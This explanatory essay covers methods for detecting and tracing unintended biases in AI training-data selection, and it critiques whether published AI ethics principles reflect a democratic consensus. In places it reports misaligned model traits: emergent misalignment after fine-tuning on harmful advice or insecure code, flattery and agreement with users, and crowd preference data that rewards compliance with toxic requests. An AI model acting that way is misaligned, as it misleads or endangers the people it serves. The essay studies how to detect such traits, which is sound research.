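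In value-based selection, the risk is greatest when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for another. A reviewer could read every document and still miss the trait. Using an unrelated model to write the data should reduce this risk, though that model's ordinary preferences in style and content could still affect the data.

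## How unintended biases can be detected and traced

Nobody reading a finished dataset can see the pages that a filter removed, and a fluent chatbot gives little sign of which examples shaped its answers. A developer who wants to find unintended biases therefore has to prepare before the selection starts, for instance by keeping a copy of the unfiltered data. The work can go in this order:

1. Record each criterion and the reason for it.
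2. Have independent selectors rate a sample again without seeing the first ratings.
3. Compare the data that the filter kept with the data it removed.
4. Train matched models with and without the selection, several times each.
5. Test the models for biases named in advance.
6. Search for biases that nobody named.
7. Trace whatever turns up back to the data.

### Recording the criterion

Suppose a company filters forum posts for civility because it wants a chatbot that does not insult customers. It might record that reason, along with its rule of removing posts that score above 0.5 on a toxicity scale and the fact that it expects to lose some heated political arguments. If the filter also removes posts about breast cancer, the company can tell from the record that this loss was unintended. Without the record, staff could later describe any awkward result as deliberate. Having to give a reason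 can also expose a criterion nobody has thought about, such as a blocklist borrowed from a search engine.

A datasheet is a standard form for such a record. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets* and modelled it on the sheets that come with electronic components. The makers of a dataset explain why they created it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and which uses would be unsuitable. They also state whether they kept the raw data, which the third step requires.

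Selectors cannot write down influences they are unaware of. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for such influences in PRISM, a public dataset. In it, 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Features the survey had not mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusal, predicted the ratings at least as well as measures of the seven qualities. Those measures were proxies calculated from the text, so some may have captured the qualities poorly. People's comments on actual answers were more informative, as those who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings. A developer could therefore ask selectors to explain particular choices as well as their general priorities.

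### Rating a sample again

For the second step, the developer draws a random sample from the unfiltered data and gives it to people who had no part in the first selection. This can catch careless ratings and rules so vague that two sensible people apply them differently.

The percentage of items on which raters agree can make a rule look clearer than it is. The two annotators who reviewed 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues agreed on 85 per cent of them, but two people who each kept 83 per cent of the sentences at random would agree 72 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

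κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these figures, kappa is (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A kappa of 0.46 is a reason for the developer to look at the disputed sentences, but the developer can't tell from it whether the annotators disagreed because of a mistake or a difference in values.

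Re-rating misses any error that both sets of selectors share, a particular risk when the second rater is a program. Stranisci and colleagues also tested three guardrails, models that check a chatbot's input or output for harmful content. Two of them agreed moderately with the C4 blocklist, with kappas of about 0.50, although, unlike the blocklist, they can take context into account. The annotators would have kept 91.3 per cent of the sentences that guardrails flagged, in a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases. A developer who used one of those two guardrails to check the blocklist might therefore be falsely reassured by their agreement.

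### Comparing kept and removed data

A low retention rate does not prove that a filter made mistakes, so the figure to compare between groups is the wrongful removal rate, the share of a group's harmless documents that the filter removes. To estimate it, readers label the harmless documents in a sample without knowing which ones the filter removed, and the developer then checks what share of those harmless documents it removed.

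Small samples can easily miss a real difference. The approximate number of harmless documents needed from each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two wrongful removal rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 5 per cent significance level, which means that if the rates were really equal, the comparison would report a difference only 5 per cent of the time. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. To distinguish a rate of 5 per cent from one of 7 per cent:

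n = 2.80² × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

If a tenth of the documents are harmful, readers must read about 2,450 from each group to find 2,200 harmless ones. At one minute per document, two groups would take one reader about 82 hours. Distinguishing a rate of 5 per cent from one of 6 per cent would take about 8,200 harmless documents per group. With 500 per group, the developer could reliably detect a difference only if the second rate were nearly 10 per cent.

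The formula assumes that the documents are independent. A developer learns less from two thousand pages from ten websites than from two thousand pages each from a different site, because pages from the same site tend to share a style and vocabulary.

The data that filters keep also need checking, since a filter can miss the harm it was meant to remove. Stranisci and colleagues ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of their four filters had flagged. Each guardrail judged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe. For Meta's Llama Guard, 69 per cent of these verdicts concerned privacy or intellectual property, which the filters were not designed to detect. Some of the verdicts are probably wrong, but human readers can use them to choose which sentences to check first.

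Comparing kept and removed data cannot reveal groups whose writing was never collected, or whose members nobody can identify from the text. It also cannot show whether removing the documents changes the model.

### Training matched models

To find out whether a filter introduced an unintended bias, the developer trains one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, keeping everything else the same. If the filter removed a tenth of the documents, the second model would also have more text to learn from. A third model, trained after removing a tenth of the documents at random, would show how much of any difference comes from having less data.

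The same problem arises in fine-tuning. A model trained on harmful medical advice may change partly because the training data is about medicine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes how to control for this by fine-tuning a second model on harmless data from the same field. Changes that appear in both models come from the subject matter, and those that appear only in the first are more likely to come from the harmful advice.

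Several training runs are necessary because chance affects the results. Itzhak and colleagues, who swapped fine-tuning data between two models, found that cognitive-bias scores varied slightly more from one random seed to another than abilities such as factual knowledge did. If a score has a standard deviation of s between seeds, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of:

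s × √(2/n)

With a standard deviation of 0.10 and three runs of each model, the standard error of the difference between the two models is 0.08, so a real change of 0.10 would be hard to tell from chance. Twelve runs of each would halve the standard error to 0.04 but cost four times as much. Few developers could afford to pretrain a large model 24 times, so most would have to use smaller models and accept that a larger one might respond differently.

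Matched training gives the best evidence that a selection caused a change, but it doesn't identify which documents were responsible. It can also miss biases that both models learned from data outside the selection. Removing every direct example of a pattern may not stop a model from learning it. In an experiment by Misra and Mahowald (2024), models trained without phrases like "a beautiful five days" still learned that such phrases are acceptable English, apparently from related constructions. A model might similarly learn a prejudice from indirect evidence after openly prejudiced remarks are removed.

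### Named biases and false alarms

The matched models are then tested for biases that the developer listed in advance, such as anchoring, agreement with the user or poorer answers to questions written in a dialect. These tests can detect small average changes that nobody would notice in conversation. They miss biases that are not on the list or that appear only in situations the test questions do not cover.

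Testing many biases produces false alarms. At a 5 per cent significance level, each test has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference where there is none. With 32 biases and no real differences, the developer should expect 32 × 0.05, or 1.6, false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95³² = 81%

Repeating the tests for ten groups of users gives 320 results, including 16 false alarms on average. Someone who reported only the most striking result would probably be reporting a false alarm. Listing the tests in advance and publishing every result makes such selective reporting easier to spot.

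Statistical corrections also help. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Stranisci and colleagues used for their comparisons between groups, is more lenient. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.) It then finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests, and treats every result up to that rank as significant.

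Suppose five of ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.021 and 0.040, and the other five give values above 0.05. With no correction, five results are significant at the 0.05 level. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the five smallest p-values are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so three results remain significant. Bonferroni's limit is 0.005 for every test, so only one result remains significant.

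A stricter significance threshold makes real biases harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons, distinguishing wrongful removal rates of 5 and 7 per cent takes about 3,750 harmless documents per group instead of 2,200. A developer could instead search half of the data freely for biases and use the other half to check the few findings that look important.

### Describing preference data in words

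Biases that no one has named are easier to look for when a program can suggest candidates. Preference data are a good place to start because they record thousands of choices, usually without the reasons for them. Two methods try to supply those reasons in plain language.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, started from an existing technique called constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and a model judges answers by it. Inverse Constitutional AI starts with the judgements and works back to a list of principles that could explain them:

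1. A language model looks at a pair of answers and the rater's choice, then proposes principles such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each principle to many pairs and notes which answer it favours, or that it is irrelevant.
5. The program discards principles that rarely apply or don't help to predict the raters' choices, and ranks the others by correct minus incorrect predictions.

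The researchers then checked how well a model could use the principles to predict choices it had not seen. In one test they reversed the choices in a dataset, so that a model could not succeed by relying on its own preferences. With principles drawn from 324 pairs, the model matched 61 per cent of the reversed choices in another 324 pairs, compared with 34 per cent without the principles.

They also used the method to look for biases in about 13,000 choices. A principle favouring "overly lengthy" answers matched 57 per cent of the choices it applied to in Chatbot Arena and 58 per cent in PRISM. A principle favouring neutrality over information matched 58 per cent in PRISM but only 41 per cent in Chatbot Arena, where most choices went against it.

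These percentages are not far from the 50 per cent expected by chance, and a match does not show that raters had the principle in mind. Several quite different lists may also predict the same choices equally well.

A list of principles also doesn't determine a decision when the principles conflict, as when one favours detail and another favours brevity. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of combining the same principles, using three datasets and six language models. One method let a language model combine them freely, and the other took a simple majority vote in which each principle counted once. The two methods agreed on only 73 per cent of pairs. The language model predicted the raters' choices with 64.5 per cent accuracy and the majority vote with 60.7 per cent.

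Models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both classed a principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent when one model judged the same pairs of answers twice. Removing weak principles and rewriting unclear ones raised how often the language model agreed with the majority vote to 78 per cent. A developer who publishes a constitution should therefore also state which model applied it and how that model resolved conflicts.

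In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found patterns in the answers before putting them into words. For each pair of answers, a program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair.

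Next, a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate with the feature. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ turns the total into a probability. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice among answers of similar length.

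Movva and colleagues measured accuracy by how often the method gave a higher score to a pair in which A won than to one in which B won. The features averaged 0.672 across seven datasets, where chance would give 0.5 and a reward model, which predicts choices without explaining them, averaged 0.766. In a dataset where raters had explained their choices, 60 per cent of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33 per cent for features picked at random.

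The most worrying discovery was in Chatbot Arena, where refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the winning answers complied with toxic requests. The researchers reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent, and other scores did not fall significantly. Few people would object to overruling voters who preferred answers with instructions for a crime, but a developer could use the same technique to reverse votes on politics or sexual content, where the voters may simply have different values.

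The descriptions can mislead anyone who doesn't read the examples behind them. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, but a reward model might still learn to penalize mentions of it everywhere, even where it is relevant.

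Movva and colleagues report that their method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI. Neither method can detect a preference for a trait if the answers being compared never differ in that trait. For example, if both answers in every pair assume that the user is rich, the choices give no evidence of whether raters like that assumption. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to show which answer is right. Their method would therefore be a poor way to find raters who reward convincing falsehoods.

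### Tracing an answer to training examples

Once a bias has turned up, the developer needs to find the data that produced it. The direct method is to remove a training example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can do this for millions of examples. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

I(z, z′) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the answer under investigation. The gradient g is the rate at which the error on an example changes as each parameter increases. The Hessian matrix H measures how sharply the average training error curves around the model's current parameters. Dividing I by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in the error on z′ if z were missing from the training data.

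A toy model of driving has one parameter, the gap it leaves to the car in front. It learns from nine drivers who leave two seconds and one who leaves one second. If the error is half the squared difference, the best value is the average, 1.9 seconds. The close follower's gradient is 1.9 − 1.0 = 0.9, and H, the second derivative of the average error, is 1. Removing that driver should therefore lengthen the gap by about 0.9/10 = 0.09 seconds, to 1.99. Retraining without that driver gives 2.0 seconds, close to the estimate.

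The calculation is much less reliable for a language model. H is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, but developers usually stop earlier. Even an exact calculation would measure the effect of only one example at a time. If 1,000 forum posts teach the same prejudice, removing any one of them will make almost no difference, so each may look harmless.

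Earlier tests of influence methods were discouraging. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) summarise one in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In another, a standard keyword search was better than an influence method at finding supporting text.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about the world, and trained two small language models from the same starting parameters. One model trained on all the sentences, and the other trained only on those without the property. If only the first model learned the property, they knew it had come from the sentences withheld from the second, and they could check whether three influence methods identified those sentences.

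The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property. The number of relevant examples, and how they were relevant, varied by setting. The largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens, far fewer than a current chatbot is trained on. Grammar and facts may also be easier to isolate than a social bias spread across thousands of documents.

Influence scores are therefore useful for deciding which documents to read first. To confirm the cause, the developer has to remove the suspect documents, retrain the model and compare it with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen documents. This can take a lot of processor time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checks by retraining took about 5,700 hours. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that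 somebody acting in bad faith could try several attribution methods and report the one that supports their claim. Choosing the method before seeing the results would make that harder.

### Flagging data before training

Persona vectors offer a way to look for a trait in the data before training on them. As a language model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. A developer prompts the model to write some answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and others that do not. The persona vector is the average activation for the first set minus the average for the second:

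v = average(h with the trait) − average(h without it)

The more an answer's activations point in the direction of v, the more strongly the model represents the trait in that answer.

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) used these vectors to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model an unwanted trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe and test their measure, called the projection difference:

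d = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is a question, y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the answer the model would already give. The function a gives the activations for each. Suppose two training answers score 3.0 for flattery, and the model's own answers would score 1.0 and 2.9. The differences are 2.0 and 0.1, so the first example is likely to make the model more flattering, while the second would teach it little new. A version that needs less compute skips the model's own answer, so it would rank the two examples equally.

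Kowal and colleagues tested several methods on four fine-tuning datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematical errors or objectionable opinions. The researchers ranked the examples by how much they were expected to increase a trait, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. Another language model then scored the trait, and its score fell substantially in every setting.

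The paper's own method, which combines a persona vector with an influence function, did best. The faster methods often did about as well as standard influence functions. For 1,000 examples, the fastest took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 seconds and a standard influence function 1,161 seconds. If the time grows in proportion, a million examples would take about 16 hours, 39 hours and 13 days on the same equipment.

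These datasets were a favourable test, because half of the examples were bad in ways a reader could identify. An accidental bias in a civility filter would probably be weaker and more scattered. The method also requires the developer to name the traits first, although the list can be long. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes an audit of 53 traits.

Pretraining data are harder to screen this way. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors for four traits were present after 0.22 per cent of one model's pretraining, but does not identify which parts of the data formed them. A developer who begins checking at fine-tuning starts with a model that already represents those traits.

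### What Article 10 requires

Parts of this procedure will become legally required in the European Union. Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether somebody can repay a loan. Providers must have suitable practices for choosing, collecting, labelling and cleaning their data. They must also set out their assumptions about what the data measure, which should reveal some proxies.

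The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act allows providers to use sensitive personal data for this purpose under strict conditions. Without such data, a company may be unable to tell whether the filter it uses to select training data treats ethnic groups differently.

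An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of certain regulated products, such as toys.

Article 10 does not specify a sample size, a statistical test or which groups to compare. A chatbot's tendency to give long answers would rarely count as the kind of bias it describes, and most chatbots fall outside it unless someone adapts them for a high-risk use. It also would not directly govern the choice of careful drivers, because cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules.

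The Act also requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, including datasheets that explain how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. Market surveillance authorities, but not the public, have the right to request this documentation and, where they need them, the datasets themselves.

### What outsiders can learn

Companies seldom let outsiders see their data, so the people a model affects mostly can't carry out the first four steps or trace a bias to its source. But they can test the model's answers. They can ask the same question in two dialects, add an irrelevant number, or change the sex of a job applicant, and repeat each comparison often enough to rule out chance. If the model treats the applicants differently, that is good evidence of a bias, even if nobody knows which documents produced it.

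Inferring the cause of a bias from a chatbot's answers is much harder. Suppose a chatbot avoids questions about transgender health. A filter may have removed relevant pages from the training data, raters may have preferred cautious answers, or a guardrail may be blocking answers the model could give. Stranisci and colleagues found that filters and guardrails can be biased in similar ways. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Llama Guard also flagged 38.1 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. The effects of a filter and a guardrail could therefore look the same in the chatbot's answers.

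With more access, outsiders can rule out some explanations for a bias. If a company publishes the model's parameters, they can run the model without the guardrail, measure persona vectors or fine-tune it. If the company describes its filter in enough detail, they can rebuild the filter and test it on public text, as Gururangan and colleagues did for GPT-3. They can also search public preference data for biases no one has named, although the company may have trained its model on different data.

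Outsiders cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether a bias was intended, because that depends on what the people who selected the training data were trying to do. To find out, outsiders need the record of the selection criterion and the reason for it, which a company could publish without releasing any training data. The company could also let an independent auditor read a confidential sample of kept and removed documents. About 2,450 documents from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference between wrongful removal rates of 5 and 7 per cent.

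## Whether published AI ethics principles amount to a democratic consensus

A developer could remove every unintended bias from the training data and still have chosen values that most people reject. Hagendorff claims that a coalition of stakeholders can keep those values in line with democratic consensus. One of the five works he cites there is *AI4People*, a 2018 statement of AI principles. Companies, governments and charities have published many such statements, and their contents overlap. If the overlap showed what the public wants, a developer could take the right values from these documents without consulting anyone.

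### How a committee wrote AI4People

AI4People began in February 2018 as a project of Atomium-EISMD, a European institute for science, media and democracy. The philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired its scientific committee of 12 experts. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) published the results that November. Ten of the 13 authors listed only universities or research bodies as affiliations. The other three worked for IBM, the internet company Naver and Digital Europe, a trade association for technology firms. None listed a trade union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation.

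The committee did not survey the public. It collected 47 principles from six existing documents, including a House of Lords report, a declaration from the University of Montreal and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include large technology companies. It then compared them with the four traditional principles of medical ethics and added a fifth:

- **Beneficence:** AI should promote people's wellbeing and dignity and help sustain the planet.
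- **Non-maleficence:** AI should not cause harm, for example by invading privacy.
- **Autonomy:** People should keep the power to decide which decisions they hand over to machines.
- **Justice:** AI should reduce unfair discrimination, and its benefits should be shared.
- **Explicability:** People should be able to understand how an AI system works and know who is responsible for it.

Floridi and colleagues called the overlap between the six documents "impressive and reassuring", but the five headings are so broad that most ethical advice would fit under one of them. Only four of the six stated autonomy explicitly, and the House of Lords version was much narrower than the others, saying only that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

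The committee described its work as a European approach and did not claim to have measured public opinion. Two of its 20 recommendations call for seeking the public's views, one through opinion polls, focus groups and structured consultation on AI policy, and the other by having the public help decide which tasks society should not delegate to AI. Both would be less necessary if the principles already expressed a democratic consensus, so the paper gives Hagendorff little support on this point.

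### What the reviews counted

Researchers have compared much larger collections of these documents. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 sets of guidelines, 88 per cent of them released after 2016, and sorted their contents into 11 principles. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 prominent documents, leaving out most company policies and most documents about a single country. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covered 200 documents from 37 countries, in five languages, and identified 17 principles.

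None of the 11 principles appeared in all 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read, but five appeared in more than half. The table compares their results with Hagendorff's.

| Theme | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (21 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 71% |
| Justice and fairness | 81% | 81% |
| Safety and avoiding harm | 71% | 71% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 81% |
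| Privacy | 56% | 81% |
| Autonomy | 40% | 33% |
| Sustainability | 17% | 71% (counted with wellbeing and the common good) |
| Solidarity | 7% | 48% (counted with inclusion and social cohesion) |

The reviews agree closely on fairness and safety. Much of their apparent disagreement about solidarity and sustainability probably comes from how the researchers grouped ideas. Hagendorff counted inclusion together with solidarity, for example, while Jobin and colleagues counted it under justice. The percentages therefore depend on the reviewers' choices as well as the documents' contents.

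They also give every document the same weight. Microsoft's 75-word principles count as much in Hagendorff's table as a 108,092-word document from the IEEE, an association of engineers.

The most popular principles changed within a few years. Corrêa and colleagues found that fairness, reliability and dignity were the most popular in 2014, when transparency was not in the top ten, but that transparency was first by 2018. They suggest that scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data for political advertising may have shifted attention. Different organisations also published in different years, so the ranking could have changed without anyone changing their mind. Nearly two-thirds of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, before chatbots came into wide use, so few of their writers were probably thinking about how to choose a chatbot's training data.

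Most of the 21 documents Hagendorff reviewed omit topics that matter for data selection. Only the Montreal declaration dealt with democratic control of AI, and only one document discussed hidden costs such as low-paid data labelling. Only two discussed cultural differences in ethical design, and they were versions of the same IEEE document. Hagendorff also observed that the most common principles tend to be those for which engineers have technical solutions, such as privacy and fairness.

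Agreement between documents is weaker evidence if their writers borrowed from one another. Jobin and colleagues counted both *AI4People* and the six documents it summarised, and Effy Vayena co-wrote both *AI4People* and the review by Jobin and colleagues. Removing a few such repeats would hardly change the percentages, but borrowed ideas are harder to correct for. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* examined 110 works by Chinese scholars that referred to ethical guidelines or rules, and more than half referred to ones from the European Union. The scholars may have found the European documents persuasive, but then a similar list of principles from China would not independently confirm them.

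### Shared words with different meanings

Two organisations can both endorse privacy but want different things. Corrêa and colleagues repeat an example of this from a review by Fjeld and colleagues, in which 97 per cent of the 36 documents mentioned privacy. A Chinese white paper from 2018 noted that AI could be used to gather more information about people than they had consented to share, while an Indian government discussion paper argued that people need to be much better informed for their consent to be effective. A developer deciding whether to train on private messages could reach opposite conclusions depending on which paper they followed.

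"Justice and fairness" is at least as broad. Jobin and colleagues put equality, diversity, inclusion, freedom from bias, access to AI and the right to challenge a decision in this one category. Private companies mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or unwanted bias. The documents also differed on who should benefit from AI. Companies tended to name their customers, while other writers named everyone, all sentient creatures or the planet.

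Reviewers can add to the ambiguity by merging categories. Corrêa and colleagues combined personal freedom, democratic values and "technological sovereignty" (a country's ability to supply its own technology) into one principle. A government that wanted its own AI industry and a campaigner who wanted people to be free to refuse automated decisions would both count as supporting it.

Jobin and colleagues conclude that the documents differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, what and whom they apply to, and how to put them into practice. Differences in the reasons need not prevent a consensus, since people can accept the same rule for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Differences in meaning are more serious because people who endorse the same principle may not be accepting the same rule.

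### Who wrote the documents

The United States and the United Kingdom produced over a third of the 84 documents in the review by Jobin and colleagues. Finland produced three and India one. No document came from a national organisation in Africa or South America. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18, while trade unions and political parties wrote one each.

The pattern was similar in the larger review, by Corrêa and colleagues. North America and western Europe supplied 132 of its 200 documents, Latin America seven and Africa one. Companies and governments each wrote about 24 per cent. Two-thirds of the documents named no authors. The researchers estimated from first names that 66 per cent of the authors named in the rest were men.

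Some of the geographical gap comes from how the researchers searched. They could read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, and they point out that African countries have debated AI in other forms, including data protection laws, academic papers and national strategies. The small number of African guidelines therefore doesn't show that Africans care less about AI, but it does mean that the apparent convergence is weak evidence of what they want.

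Hagendorff was more critical of AI ethics guidelines in 2019 than when he cited *AI4People* two years later. He found that only 37 per cent of the named authors in his sample were women, and he used Carol Gilligan's work to argue that the guidelines reflected a male-dominated ethics of justice and mostly ignored care and social relationships. Attributing an ethical outlook to the authors' sex is questionable, but the group's narrowness is a good reason to doubt that it can speak for the public.

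Principles written by an unrepresentative group might still match what most people believe, but counting more documents from similar groups can't show whether they do. There is reason to check, because AI practitioners and the American public ranked values differently in the survey described earlier.

### From "fairness" to a rule about slurs

Even if everyone affected by a chatbot agreed that its training data should be selected fairly, the developer would still need a rule for posts containing a slur that some members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly way.

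One rule removes every post containing the slur. Its supporters can argue that this is fair because it gives the group the strongest protection from abuse and treats every writer alike. They can also argue that a chatbot has no friendly way to use the word because it isn't a member of the group. The other rule keeps the group's own reclaimed use. Its supporters can argue that this is fair because members of the group should be able to talk in their own way without being excluded from the data. A model that has seen the word only as an insult, or not at all, may also misread their ordinary conversation. Both sides can cite the guidelines, since non-discrimination and diversity both fall under fairness.

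Suppose 1,000 posts contain a slur, of which 700 are insults and 300 are friendly uses by members of the group it targets. Removing every post with the slur loses all 300 friendly uses. A classifier that correctly identifies 80 per cent of each kind would keep 240 friendly uses but also 140 insults, so 37 per cent of the posts it kept would be abusive. If the group's members wrote 3,000 posts altogether, removing every post with the slur would delete 10 per cent of their posts, while using the classifier would delete 2 per cent.

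| Rule | Insults kept | Friendly uses kept | Share of the group's posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every post with the slur | 0 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 10% |
| Keep posts classed as reclaimed use | 140 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 2% |

The developer cannot work out from the word "fairness" whether keeping 240 friendly posts justifies keeping 140 insults. A better classifier would make the choice easier, but building one might require guessing each writer's ethnicity or sexuality, which conflicts with privacy. Jobin and colleagues found no clear guidance on which principle should take priority in such cases. The developer could also keep the friendly posts in pretraining and use fine-tuning to discourage the chatbot from using the slur. That would address the objection to outsiders using it, but would disappoint a member of the group who wanted help with a song lyric that contains it.

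Hagendorff's proposal seems to favour removal, because he lists slang and invectives as signs of low-quality text. Members of the group might disagree with him and with each other.

People who agree on what fairness means still have to decide how much unfairness to tolerate. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, describes how hard it is to draw a measurable and enforceable line between acceptable and unacceptable levels of bias. In the example, somebody who favours the second rule might accept 20 remaining insults but not 140.

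### Mittelstadt's objection, and what principles are good for

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that concepts such as fairness and dignity are "essentially contested", meaning that reasonable people interpret them differently because of their different political and philosophical beliefs. Writers who need many organisations to agree tend to choose such words because they are vague, so the disagreement appears only when somebody tries to apply them.

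He then argues that a consensus on principles does not justify the rules people derive from them. In the slur example, a developer might go from "be fair" to "give each group's speech equal room", then to "keep reclaimed uses", and finally to "keep posts that score above 0.8 on this classifier". Each step involves a new choice that needs its own justification, because someone who accepted the first statement has not necessarily accepted the last.

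Mittelstadt also compares AI development with medicine, where principles have had more success. He lists four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

- **A common aim.** Doctors are supposed to put the patient's interests first, while a company's main legal duty is to its shareholders.
- **A professional history.** Medical ethics developed over centuries, and doctors revised their standards after abuses such as the Nazis' experiments on prisoners.
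- **Ways to apply principles.** Ethics committees, licensing bodies and past cases help doctors decide what a principle requires.
- **Accountability.** Medicine has strong legal and professional means of holding practitioners to account.

The comparison makes medicine look slightly better than it is. Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals also have to watch their budgets and that private firms develop many treatments, but he replies that strict regulation protects patients from these pressures. AI law has expanded since he wrote, and the EU's rules on data for high-risk systems will supply some of the accountability he found missing. However, those rules don't require developers to put users first, the way doctors must with patients, and even if they did, his point about deriving rules from principles would still hold.

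Defenders of published principles can reply that the principles were never meant to settle every case, and that they give people a shared vocabulary and a basis for complaint. Mittelstadt himself credits the principles of medical ethics with giving people a common language to identify bad conduct. If a company promises fairness and a speaker of a minority dialect discovers that its filter removes a quarter of her community's harmless writing, she can quote the promise and ask the company what it meant. Without that promise, she would first have to persuade the company that fairness was its concern.

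A complaint also needs somebody with the power to act on it. *AI4People* recommended an AI ombudsperson and a guided process for complaints, similar to a freedom of information request. Most guidelines have no such mechanism, and Hagendorff argued that companies use their voluntary principles to persuade legislators that binding laws are unnecessary. If so, the dialect speaker could be worse off with published principles than with a law and no principles.

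There is also some evidence that developers do not act on principles they have read. Hagendorff describes an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from their field. Those who had seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, did not answer significantly differently from those who had not. Hagendorff concludes that guidelines have almost no effect, which is a little strong because the study could have missed a small one. The experiment also tested only whether a code changes individual decisions, not whether it helps outsiders to complain.

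The defence of principles therefore has some merit, but it does not support Hagendorff's appeal to consensus, because the dialect speaker and the company can both use the word "fairness" and still disagree about the filter.

### What governments add by adopting principles

Governments have a better claim to speak for the public than a committee of experts, at least in countries where voters can remove their government. The widest agreement among governments is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. Twenty-four experts prepared the first draft, UNESCO consulted the public, and governments negotiated the final text. Its ten principles resemble those in the earlier guidelines and include fairness, privacy, safety, human oversight and transparency.

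Adoption by so many states corrects part of the geographical imbalance, because African and Latin American governments that barely appear in the reviews had a vote. The United States, which produced 58 of the 200 documents in Corrêa and colleagues' sample, had no vote because it was not a member at the time. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States, had adopted its own recommendation on AI in 2019, but with far fewer countries.

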